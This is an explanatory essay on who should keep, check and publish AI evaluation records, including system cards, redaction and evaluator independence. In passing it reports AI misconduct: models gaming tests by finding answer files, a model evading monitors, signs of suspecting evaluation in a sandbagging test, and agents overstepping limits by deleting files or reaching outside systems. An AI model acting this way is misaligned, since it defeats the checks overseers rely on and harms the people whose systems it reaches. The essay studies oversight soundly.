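# Who should hold and release verifiable track records of AI systems

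## What an AI track record contains and who controls it today

The track record of an AI system is the evidence of how it has behaved in tests and in use. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models before release, and outside organisations, government institutes and academics also test some of them. Each test leaves an evaluation record: the setup, the version of the system, the transcripts, the scores and the written findings. These records and reports of problems in use make up the track record of a system or of the company behind it. Customers, insurers and regulators use them to decide whether to buy, cover or permit a system. Anyone who uses a record to make a decision, including another AI agent, is a relying party.

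People who rely on an AI system can seldom repeat the tests run on it, so they must trust someone else's account of the results. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that outsiders often could not tell whether developers lived up to their published principles. They asked developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine, and recommended third-party auditing, audit trails and the sharing of incidents. All of these now exist in some form, but most of the evidence still comes from the company that built the system or goes through that company before anyone else sees it.

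### One test, from contract to publication

In an invented example, a developer named Calder plans to release a model, Osprey 4, in May. In February it contracts Fenwick, a third-party evaluator (an organisation that tests systems it did not build), to test how well the model can break into computer networks. The contract covers confidentiality and lets Calder review whatever Fenwick wants to publish.

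Before Fenwick has the model, it writes the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft report with gaps for the numbers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does much the same and calls it preregistration. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives time pressure as the reason, since a launch may be imminent when testing starts.

In March Calder provides access to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one point in training, and to another copy without the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests. Fenwick records the exact identifier of each because Calder will keep changing the model until May. Real evaluators receive similar packages. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists what it received for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version,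 the model's raw chain of thought (its written intermediate reasoning), a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire.

The record also includes the test setup, which covers the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the budget and the "harness", the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep track of its work and retry. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state all of this, along with the claim the test is meant to support and the checks for misleading results. The setup can greatly affect the results. In a UK AISI cyber test cited by OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%.

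Fenwick runs 60 tasks five times each. Each of the 300 runs leaves a transcript with the model's messages, the commands it issued and what the computer returned. The automatic scorer marks 174 runs as successes, or 58%. Fenwick's staff then read the transcripts and find that in 24 of those runs the model had found a file containing the answer and never broke into anything. Counting these runs as failures lowers the score to 50%, while dropping them gives 54%. A reader who sees only one of these numbers cannot tell which rule produced it.

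METR faced the same choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its result depended heavily on how it counted cheating attempts. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

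In April, Fenwick sends Calder about forty pages of draft findings. Calder asks Fenwick to redact (remove before publication) specified information, including a description of a safeguard Calder has not announced. In May, the public gets one paragraph in Calder's system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Such summaries can be very short. Anthropic's summary of its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 covered METR's testing in a single sentence, which said the testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment".

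A system card is therefore the developer's account of many evaluation records, most of which stay private. Outsiders can still examine that account. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess the reporting rather than the models.

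### How records accumulate

An AI system's track record also includes what happens after testing. In June, a customer's Osprey 4 agent deletes files it was told to copy. The customer complains, and Calder's engineers write an incident report covering what happened, which version was running and what they changed afterwards, but Fenwick never learns of the incident.

Incidents can also change the meaning of old test records. In late July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. This review would have been impossible if Anthropic had kept only the scores. Anthropic later raised its rating of catastrophic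 risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incident disclosures. Incidents also happen at outside evaluators. OpenAI described how a misconfigured test environment at Irregular, a security testing firm, let models onto the public internet.

Some incident reports reach public collections. The AI Incident Database catalogues harms and near misses, largely from press coverage. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes METR's collection of agent incidents, which draws on system cards, companies' private reports and its own tests. Such collections can include only incidents that someone noticed and was willing to disclose.

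Test results accumulate as well. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations since March 2023, with the date of each and whether the developer took part. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger shared repository, with more than 200,000 results from 22,235 models. Each entry has fields for who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, the settings and the scores, with an optional file for transcripts. These fields can help explain why scores differ. For example, the repository keeps two scores from different sources for LLaMA 65B on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because the tests were run with different software.

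### Five powers over a record

Ownership of a record combines five powers that can belong to different parties, so asking who "owns" it is not very helpful. The holder keeps the record and can produce it on demand. The release right is the power to decide who, if anyone, may see it and when.

| Power | What it allows | Who has it in the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping | Storing the record and producing it on demand | Fenwick for the transcripts, Calder for the checkpoint and the incident report |
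| Reading | Seeing the contents | Fenwick's project staff; Calder for the draft findings |
| Correcting | Changing or annotating the contents | Fenwick for its own report, Calder for the system card |
| Transferring | Passing the record to another keeper | Fenwick, but only with Calder's consent |
| Releasing | Deciding who else may see it, and when | Calder |

An evaluator may limit which of its own staff can read a record. At METR, only the researchers on a given evaluation can see the model's output, and according to METR (2026), staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". The developer, in turn, may be able to read the evaluator's test questions, because an evaluator usually reaches an unreleased model through the developer's servers. UK AISI mentions guarantees against logging as one protection, and OpenAI offers not to retain data "where needed", according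 to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The contract excerpts in that document treat the output of unreleased models, and the assessor's work based on it, as OpenAI's confidential information, so an evaluator can hold a complete set of transcripts and have no right to show them to anyone.

Published results are corrected in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a dated change log. Within three weeks of publication, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because of a misconfiguration. It also removed a plot and rewrote a section on how the model reasons about its graders. The log gives the reason for the new HealthBench scores but does not list the old ones. Batzner and colleagues chose a stricter rule for their repository, under which nobody can alter an accepted record and errors lead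 to a separate correction or retraction.

Sharing a track record doesn't require publishing it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. A method for defeating a model's safeguards might go to the developer and a government institute, while the public gets only a general description. ISED calls this "selective disclosure", a phrase that more often means publishing favourable results and leaving out unfavourable ones. One organisation can also hold a record that another wrote. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* shows that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, hosts a developer's own description of its testing.

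People argue most about the release right. METR wrote that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that rested on non-public information, although the company's review changed none of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes different terms for a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own non-public information. They were also allowed to leave the assessment without the public learning of it.

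### What makes a record verifiable

A party relying on a record needs it to be authentic, to be about the system it names, to describe the test as it was run, and to include everything relevant.

Authenticity is the easiest property to establish technically. A digital signature shows that a file came from a particular party and that nobody has altered it since. An attestation is a digitally signed statement that a particular test of a particular system gave a particular result. Few records have an attestation. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the evaluation services of three cloud vendors, including Amazon and Google, and found that none cryptographically signs the results.

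Tying a record to a system is difficult because the provider can change the weights (the numbers that training produces), the instructions, the filters or the serving software without changing the public model name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, analysed 69,600 observations of an identifier that OpenAI attaches to its models' responses. Over two months, none of the six model names studied referred reliably to one configuration, including dated versions that customers choose because they expect them to stay fixed. One remedy is a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes comparing the hash of the weights at testing with the hash at deployment.

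Proving which model ran does not prove which test it was given. *Attestable Audits* (2025) treats these as separate goals and proposes to meet both by running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can sign a statement of what it ran (an attestation). *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a limit of attestation in a related use. It can show that the approved model applied the approved criteria, but not that the criteria are sound.

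Without such hardware, the usual way to check a result is to rerun the test, but published records rarely give enough detail to do so. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, found that 96.5% of 50,461 reported results lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. When developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none.

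Completeness, the absence of gaps in the record, is the hardest of the four requirements because it concerns files that the relying party does not have and may not know exist. The other three concern a file it already has. Suppose Calder runs a noisy test ten times, and each run has a one-in-ten chance of a flattering score through luck alone. The chance of at least one flattering score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Calder can publish that run with a valid signature, the right hash and a full transcript, without mentioning the other nine. *MemStrata* (2026), which includes its own system of hashes and signatures, acknowledges that they reveal later changes but do not stop someone from selecting favourable outcomes elsewhere.

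Somebody other than Calder could detect the missing nine only if they had seen every run or held a list of planned tests that Calder made before it had any results. Such lists are rare. Reuel and colleagues checked 635 benchmarks for a link to a preregistered plan and found none. A promise of completeness also means little until someone has defined which tests and incidents belong in the record, because a developer may test a model thousands of times during training and hardly anyone wants all of those results.

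### Who has these powers now

Developers hold most of the records. They keep the models, internal tests and customer reports, write and amend the system cards, and usually decide whether an outside test happens before release. Evaluators under contract keep transcripts and draft findings but often need permission to publish what they learned from unreleased models. Government institutes can combine test results with classified knowledge, but their early access may depend on the developer. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld a new model from British testers in September 2026. Benchmark operators, who run the same test on many models, control their own questions and rankings and can generally publish results for public models freely. Editors of public incident databases can correct and release their entries but have no general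 right to see a company's internal reports.

This arrangement gives the developer a conflict of interest. Good results help it win customers and investors, while bad ones can delay a launch or draw regulatory scrutiny. Yet the same company often chooses the test, the setup, the scoring rule and what goes in the system card. This can be a problem even when developers are honest, and they do publish unwelcome findings. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors in adversarial tests. But readers of that card cannot tell whether there was anything worse to report.

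There are four main proposals for who should hold and release the evidence. The first would leave it with developers. Its supporters argue that internal teams know their systems best and that outside assessments, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, puts it, "complement – but do not replace" internal processes. The second would have independent evaluators keep their own records and publish them without the developer's permission. The third would have governments hold the records, with legal powers to demand them and to decide what the public sees. The fourth is for portable records, which can move between platforms or owners and which anyone can check without asking the issuer.

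## The case for developers keeping and publishing their own records

Developers argue that the company that builds a model is best placed to test it, explain the results and decide which details are safe to publish. They don't oppose outside testing and often pay for it, but they want the results to go into a record that the developer keeps and releases. In the invented example, Calder would pass Fenwick's findings to its safety staff, fix the flaws and then publish an account that leaves out trade secrets, customers' data and anything that would help an attacker.

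### Access and context

A developer's internal teams have the weights, the training history, the customer reports and every earlier version of the model, while an outside evaluator sees only what the developer sends. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report on its members' practices, explains why this makes tests hard to repeat. The evaluator may need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. Repeating a test also takes time and computing power, and the model's answers vary between runs. The Forum therefore expects evaluators to concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold.

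Some tests are impractical for almost anyone outside a major lab. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained it further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI did this itself because few other organisations had the infrastructure. Outside assessors then spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and their comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for not adopting the rest.

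A developer's knowledge can also improve a test that someone else runs. After reading an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic staff concluded that they could have helped the group find more concerning behaviour if they had known its approach. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) cite this episode in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* as a challenge to their own view that evaluators need privacy from developers. They reply that a developer could give the evaluator more access and information. The evaluator might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but it would stay more independent.

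However, full access doesn't guarantee a good test. Anthropic's history of its safety policy (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. Developers may also fail to read the records they hold. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office (2026) noted that the earliest incident in the company's cybersecurity tests happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

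Outsiders have also found problems that insiders missed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) reports a similar exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that developers alone are "simply inadequate" at fully understanding the technology and its risks. Developers' access is a good reason to involve them in testing, but a weaker reason to leave the record to them alone.

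### How developers publish

Before OpenAI publishes a system card, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results of tests for severe risks. In the card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI reported that the group had placed both below the "High" threshold in all three risk categories the company tracks. OpenAI both set the threshold and judged whether the models reached it.

System cards describe a model at launch, so in May 2025 OpenAI added a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for results over time. It covers how often models make things up or produce harmful content, and how often attempts to bypass their safeguards succeed. OpenAI promised to update the page periodically, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reports that OpenAI described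 the contents as "a subset" of its safety results. Readers can use the hub to check whether a published score has changed, but they can't see the results OpenAI left out.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports that aren't tied to launches, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for one every three to six months. Each report must describe the catastrophic risks considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis if a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has analysed publicly.

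Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends that companies publish risk reports, which review the evidence about current and near-future risk. It warns that publishing only safety cases, which argue that a system is safe enough, would be bad for public understanding.

Anthropic has included bad news in its own reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's August report corrected the one from February, in which the company had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) said the company had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He found the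 report moderately reassuring, provided that Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst.

Developers also publish guidance for outside evaluators. The Forum's technical report lists three jobs evaluators could do: checking the developer's own tests, testing the model by other methods and supplying expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 asks them to match the test to the claim. They should use the strongest realistic setup to estimate the most a model can do, and the same tasks, scoring and budget to compare two models. If a model is still improving at the largest budget tried, they should report its score as a lower bound.

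The playbook also calls for evidence that might complicate a good result. Apollo Research, an evaluator, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test, compared with none of the control samples. OpenAI cites this as the kind of detail readers need, but makes disclosing it "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Since evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish, the company has a say in which concerns justify withholding details.

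Outside the leading labs, self-publication is common but uneven. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, which is similar to a system card but often much shorter, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. The number of safety and governance terms in a card was almost unrelated to the model's popularity and depended mainly on who made the model. Counting terms is a crude measure of quality, but the result gives little support to the idea that users reward developers for thorough records.

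### Trade secrets

Some of what developers want to hide is valuable. Bucknall and colleagues mention model weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, training methods, and the model's architecture (its internal structure). They cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a competitor could save a lot by copying them. Developers might also have less respectable motives, such as hiding training data to avoid copyright claims, or blurring version details so that they can show evaluators one model and sell another.

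The usual compromise is to redact agreed categories of information. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised public transparency except where publishing information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as governments. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a normalised figure for its internal computing use instead of the raw amount, or tell auditors immediately how a new model relates to older ones and tell the public after a short delay.

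Anthropic's policy lists four grounds for redaction: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company promises to disclose each redaction and to try to give a brief reason. But the list is open-ended ("include but are not limited to"), and the intellectual property ground extends to "other confidential business information", which could easily cover an embarrassing result. The contents page of Anthropic's first risk report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers cannot tell what its subject is.

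When a developer redacts a public report, an outside reviewer who sees the hidden text can help readers judge it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of Anthropic's report that included five passages missing from the public one, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's policy asks such reviewers to say publicly whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they matter to any disagreement. However, the policy requires a full review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. A trust that forms part of Anthropic's governance can request a review in other cases.

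Categories also leave room for bargaining. After its pilot with four developers, METR acknowledged that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and called for clearer standards on what the assessor and the public should see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a possible minimum in which the developer may block publication of the findings but the public still learns the assessment's purpose and dates. A relying party would then know that a record existed and could ask for it.

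### Testing without revealing secrets

Redaction protects secrets after a test, but both sides also have secrets to protect while it is running. Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as an overlap between what one party wants to hide, P, and what the other needs to know, R. The problem is mutual when the overlap exists in both directions:

P(developer) ∩ R(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and P(evaluator) ∩ R(developer) ≠ ∅

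For example, Calder wants to hide how its safety filters work, but Fenwick needs to know this to interpret the model's refusals. Fenwick wants to keep its 60 tasks secret, but Calder wants proof that Fenwick is keeping to the agreed limits, and the simplest way to get it would be to watch Fenwick work.

Bucknall and colleagues use the Volkswagen emissions scandal to explain why evaluators need privacy. Volkswagen's software detected the official test from details such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running, then changed the car's emissions controls. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. It could also train a later model on the questions, and evaluators can't reliably check a promise not to keep test data. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles,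 therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private questions.

One solution is a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer must give up some control and both sides must trust the intermediary.

Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data, so a developer could prove that a particular model produced a score while keeping the model's weights secret. But the audit designs that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed in early 2025 let the developer see the whole audit. They knew of no work on using cryptography to guarantee that the company running the model wasn't recording the evaluator's questions.

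Trusted execution environments can in principle hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer, but an early demonstration could only run benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Giving every model version an arbitrary identifier is much simpler, and it lets evaluators refer to a specific version without learning how it was built.

None of these methods transfers the right to release results. Calder could run a fully private test and still suppress the score. Trade secrets can justify removing a passage from a record, but rarely justify hiding that a test took place or its general results.

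### Dangerous details

An evaluation record can contain instructions for causing harm. ISED's guidance recommends maximum transparency by default, with exceptions for dangerous datasets, methods of defeating safeguards, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. When evaluators withhold a dataset, they should still explain how they built and checked it, and possibly provide some made-up examples.

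Developers can still publish a lot safely, including the uncertainty in a score. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. The exception for test questions also weakens the case for developers holding the records. Because a developer could train on the questions, ISED considers impartial third parties well suited to keeping hidden test sets and running the tests.

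The Forum has made more specific proposals for biology, where even the choice of tasks might give someone ideas. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information among three audiences:

| Audience | Information they would normally receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, main findings and limitations |
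| Trusted networks, including governments and other developers | Full descriptions of possible attacks, detailed methods and detailed analysis |
| Those responsible for managing the risk | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

Who should see a result can depend on what it shows. The Forum would normally publish the model's name and the main findings, but not if the findings point to a serious vulnerability. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Some experts want extra openness, however, when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Both rules have good safety reasons, but together they give the public more detail about reassuring results than alarming ones, which is also what a developer protecting its reputation would do. Publishing the overall risk level in every case would reduce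 this problem.

Developers also want time to fix flaws before attackers hear of them. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to make improvements. The Forum suggests sharing a vulnerability more widely after a fix or after a set period, such as 12 months. Without the time limit, a company could hide an unfixed flaw from its customers indefinitely.

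Sharing sensitive records also creates more places where they can leak. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. After incidents during outside cyber tests, OpenAI said it would review its rules for isolating such tests and handling passwords. Developers have similar problems too. According to The Next Web, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to use models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work, and the route stayed open for several weeks. Security is a reason to limit the number of holders and choose them carefully, but it doesn't show that the developer should be the only one.

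### Whether compulsory disclosure discourages testing

Redaction does less to answer the deterrence argument, which is that a company required to publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look. METR, which published its views on what companies should share in June 2025, concedes this. Charnock and colleagues cite METR for the concern that pressure to disclose could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely.

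Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a test costs Calder $50,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw. Finding the flaw early would save $2 million, so the expected saving is $200,000 and the test is worth running. Now suppose Calder must publish any flaw it finds, at a cost of $3 million in lost sales. Finding one would leave it $1 million worse off than not knowing. With the $50,000 fee and a 10% chance of losing $1 million, the test now loses $150,000 on average, so a company that cared only about money would skip it.

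Confidential reporting is one way to restore the incentive to test. If Calder could report the flaw privately at a cost of $1 million, the test would be worth an average of $50,000 to it. Charnock and colleagues recommend confidential reviews for companies reluctant to reveal weak internal practices. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which protect those who report a risk from some of the legal consequences. Confidential reporting keeps the bad result out of the public record, but a company protected by a safe harbour can still publish it.

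In the example, a duty to test backed by an expected fine of more than $150,000 would be enough to make Calder run the test. But Calder could still choose a weak one. If the weak test cost the same and had only a 2% chance of finding the flaw, the expected loss would fall to $70,000. Calder would have fulfilled its duty and could publish a clean result.

OpenAI's playbook uses the term "measurement failure" for cases where testers could have drawn out a model's abilities but didn't. A duty to test would therefore need to specify both the topic and the effort required, including the budget, tools and number of attempts. These rules would need frequent updates as models and testing methods change.

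Anthropic has voluntarily accepted a duty of this kind. In its policy, it promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk and sharing what it finds, but it doesn't define "significant." About once a year, an outside reviewer is to check whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were sound. Anthropic can also change its own rules. In 2024, it reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, which may well have produced better tests. Laws in California and elsewhere now impose some duties that a company cannot rewrite. Even under these laws, an outsider would need to see the transcripts and the test setup to judge how hard the company had looked for risks.

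## The case for independent evaluators who publish without permission

Supporters of independent evaluators would let an outside organisation hold the transcripts and publish them. In the invented example, Fenwick would keep the 300 transcripts from its test of Osprey 4, write its own report and choose when to release it. Calder could ask Fenwick to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but it couldn't stop the report or change its conclusions.

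The main argument for letting evaluators publish without permission is that a company veto distorts the public record even when every published report is accurate. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 models from 20 companies and finds serious flaws in five. If each company must approve the report on its own model, and four of the five with bad results refuse, the public sees 15 clean reports and one bad one. Serious flaws then appear in about 6% of published reports, although 25% of the tested models have them. Companies with good models lose too, because readers who know about the veto will discount every clean report.

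However, developers give evaluators access voluntarily, and they may refuse an evaluator that insists on publishing everything. Evaluators have gained much stronger rights to publish since 2023, but they have usually given something up in return.

### Evidence as well as verdicts

An evaluator with an unrestricted right to publish could still release only a one-sentence judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should also publish the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Her argument starts from the lack of settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI systems, whereas financial auditors can check a company's accounts against agreed rules. Developers' claims about this risk are often too vague to confirm or refute, and a model that does well on an alignment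 benchmark may have learned only to do well on that benchmark.

Cotra therefore thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for creative ways to test them and publishing as much of the data as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

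Other developers would benefit. Companies find it hard, socially and legally, to share safety methods with competitors in private, so they learn from each other's public reports, which rarely contain enough detail to copy a technique. Scientists outside the industry would also benefit. They now know too little to take much part in debates about safety standards. Cotra expects them to balance safety and speed differently from company employees, since they would also suffer from a catastrophe but would gain less from going faster.

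Her last argument is that published evidence lets people evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated thoroughly, and a developer can safely hire a lenient one. If Fenwick reports only that Osprey 4 has "moderate" hacking ability, readers have to take its word. If it reports 174 apparent successes, explains that the model found the answer file in 24 of them and publishes those transcripts, readers can work out both the 50% and the 54% score and decide which makes more sense.

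Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, because they have limited staff and must negotiate redactions. METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face breach included an appendix on methods but not the researchers' prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could. But as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes, the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. The missing prompts are therefore a significant gap, because an outsider can't repeat that analysis without them.

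METR's work on Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows both the value of outside access and the problem with verdicts published without evidence. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could make that correction only because it had seen the private version. Brinsa objects that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence for it.

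### From secrecy to redaction

When METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in its first evaluation project, which it dates to March 2023, it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the two companies what it found. It was then part of the Alignment Research Center and worked under non-disclosure agreements. It couldn't train GPT-4 further to draw out hidden abilities, and it never had the model's final version. METR later asked people not to describe this work as an audit.

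In November 2025, OpenAI released contract excerpts that allow evaluators to use their work in non-commercial research and publications, provided that they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it also gives the company a say when it and the evaluator merely disagree about what a result means.

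The excerpts treat even the contract's terms as confidential, so an evaluator might need permission to explain why it couldn't publish something. A model counts as "non-public" if OpenAI hasn't released it by the proposed publication date, and the definition covers individual versions and snapshots. Under similar terms, waiting for the launch would help Fenwick publish its results on the public version of Osprey 4, but not those on the copy without safeguards, which Calder never intends to release. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people would still be deciding whether to use the model.

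OpenAI's redactions could be modest in practice. After METR published its report on GPT-5 in August 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions. Readers can see from a list like this what kind of evidence is missing, and it reveals no secrets, so there is little reason not to include one in every report.

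METR also gained the power to check a company's redactions when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage in October 2025. METR (2025) read the drafts with and without redactions, obtained further non-public evidence from the company and discussed the redactions in its published review, though Anthropic still decided what to remove. METR can also publish criticism in such a review. After reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it said publicly that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

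The participating companies had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public version and sent the companies a draft as notice a week before publication. It made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

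The main weakness of these terms was that a company could withdraw without the public knowing. It could do so for any reason until it approved some of its non-public information for the report. METR prepared the private reports before that point, so a company could in principle have read METR's findings about it, disliked them and left without the public learning that it had ever taken part. METR offered this option partly to protect its working relationships with developers. Announcing the participants at the start would have made any withdrawal visible, but fewer companies might have taken part.

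METR also told readers about redactions only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The companies had no veto, but METR still needed their cooperation for future work.

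A similar concern affected the Hugging Face investigation. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they didn't want to deter developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction.

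### The terms evaluators want

An evaluator negotiating alone can't easily refuse a developer's terms, so some evaluators have agreed on shared terms. AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It sets "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations and includes questions about the conditions of each test and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, helped develop AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard.

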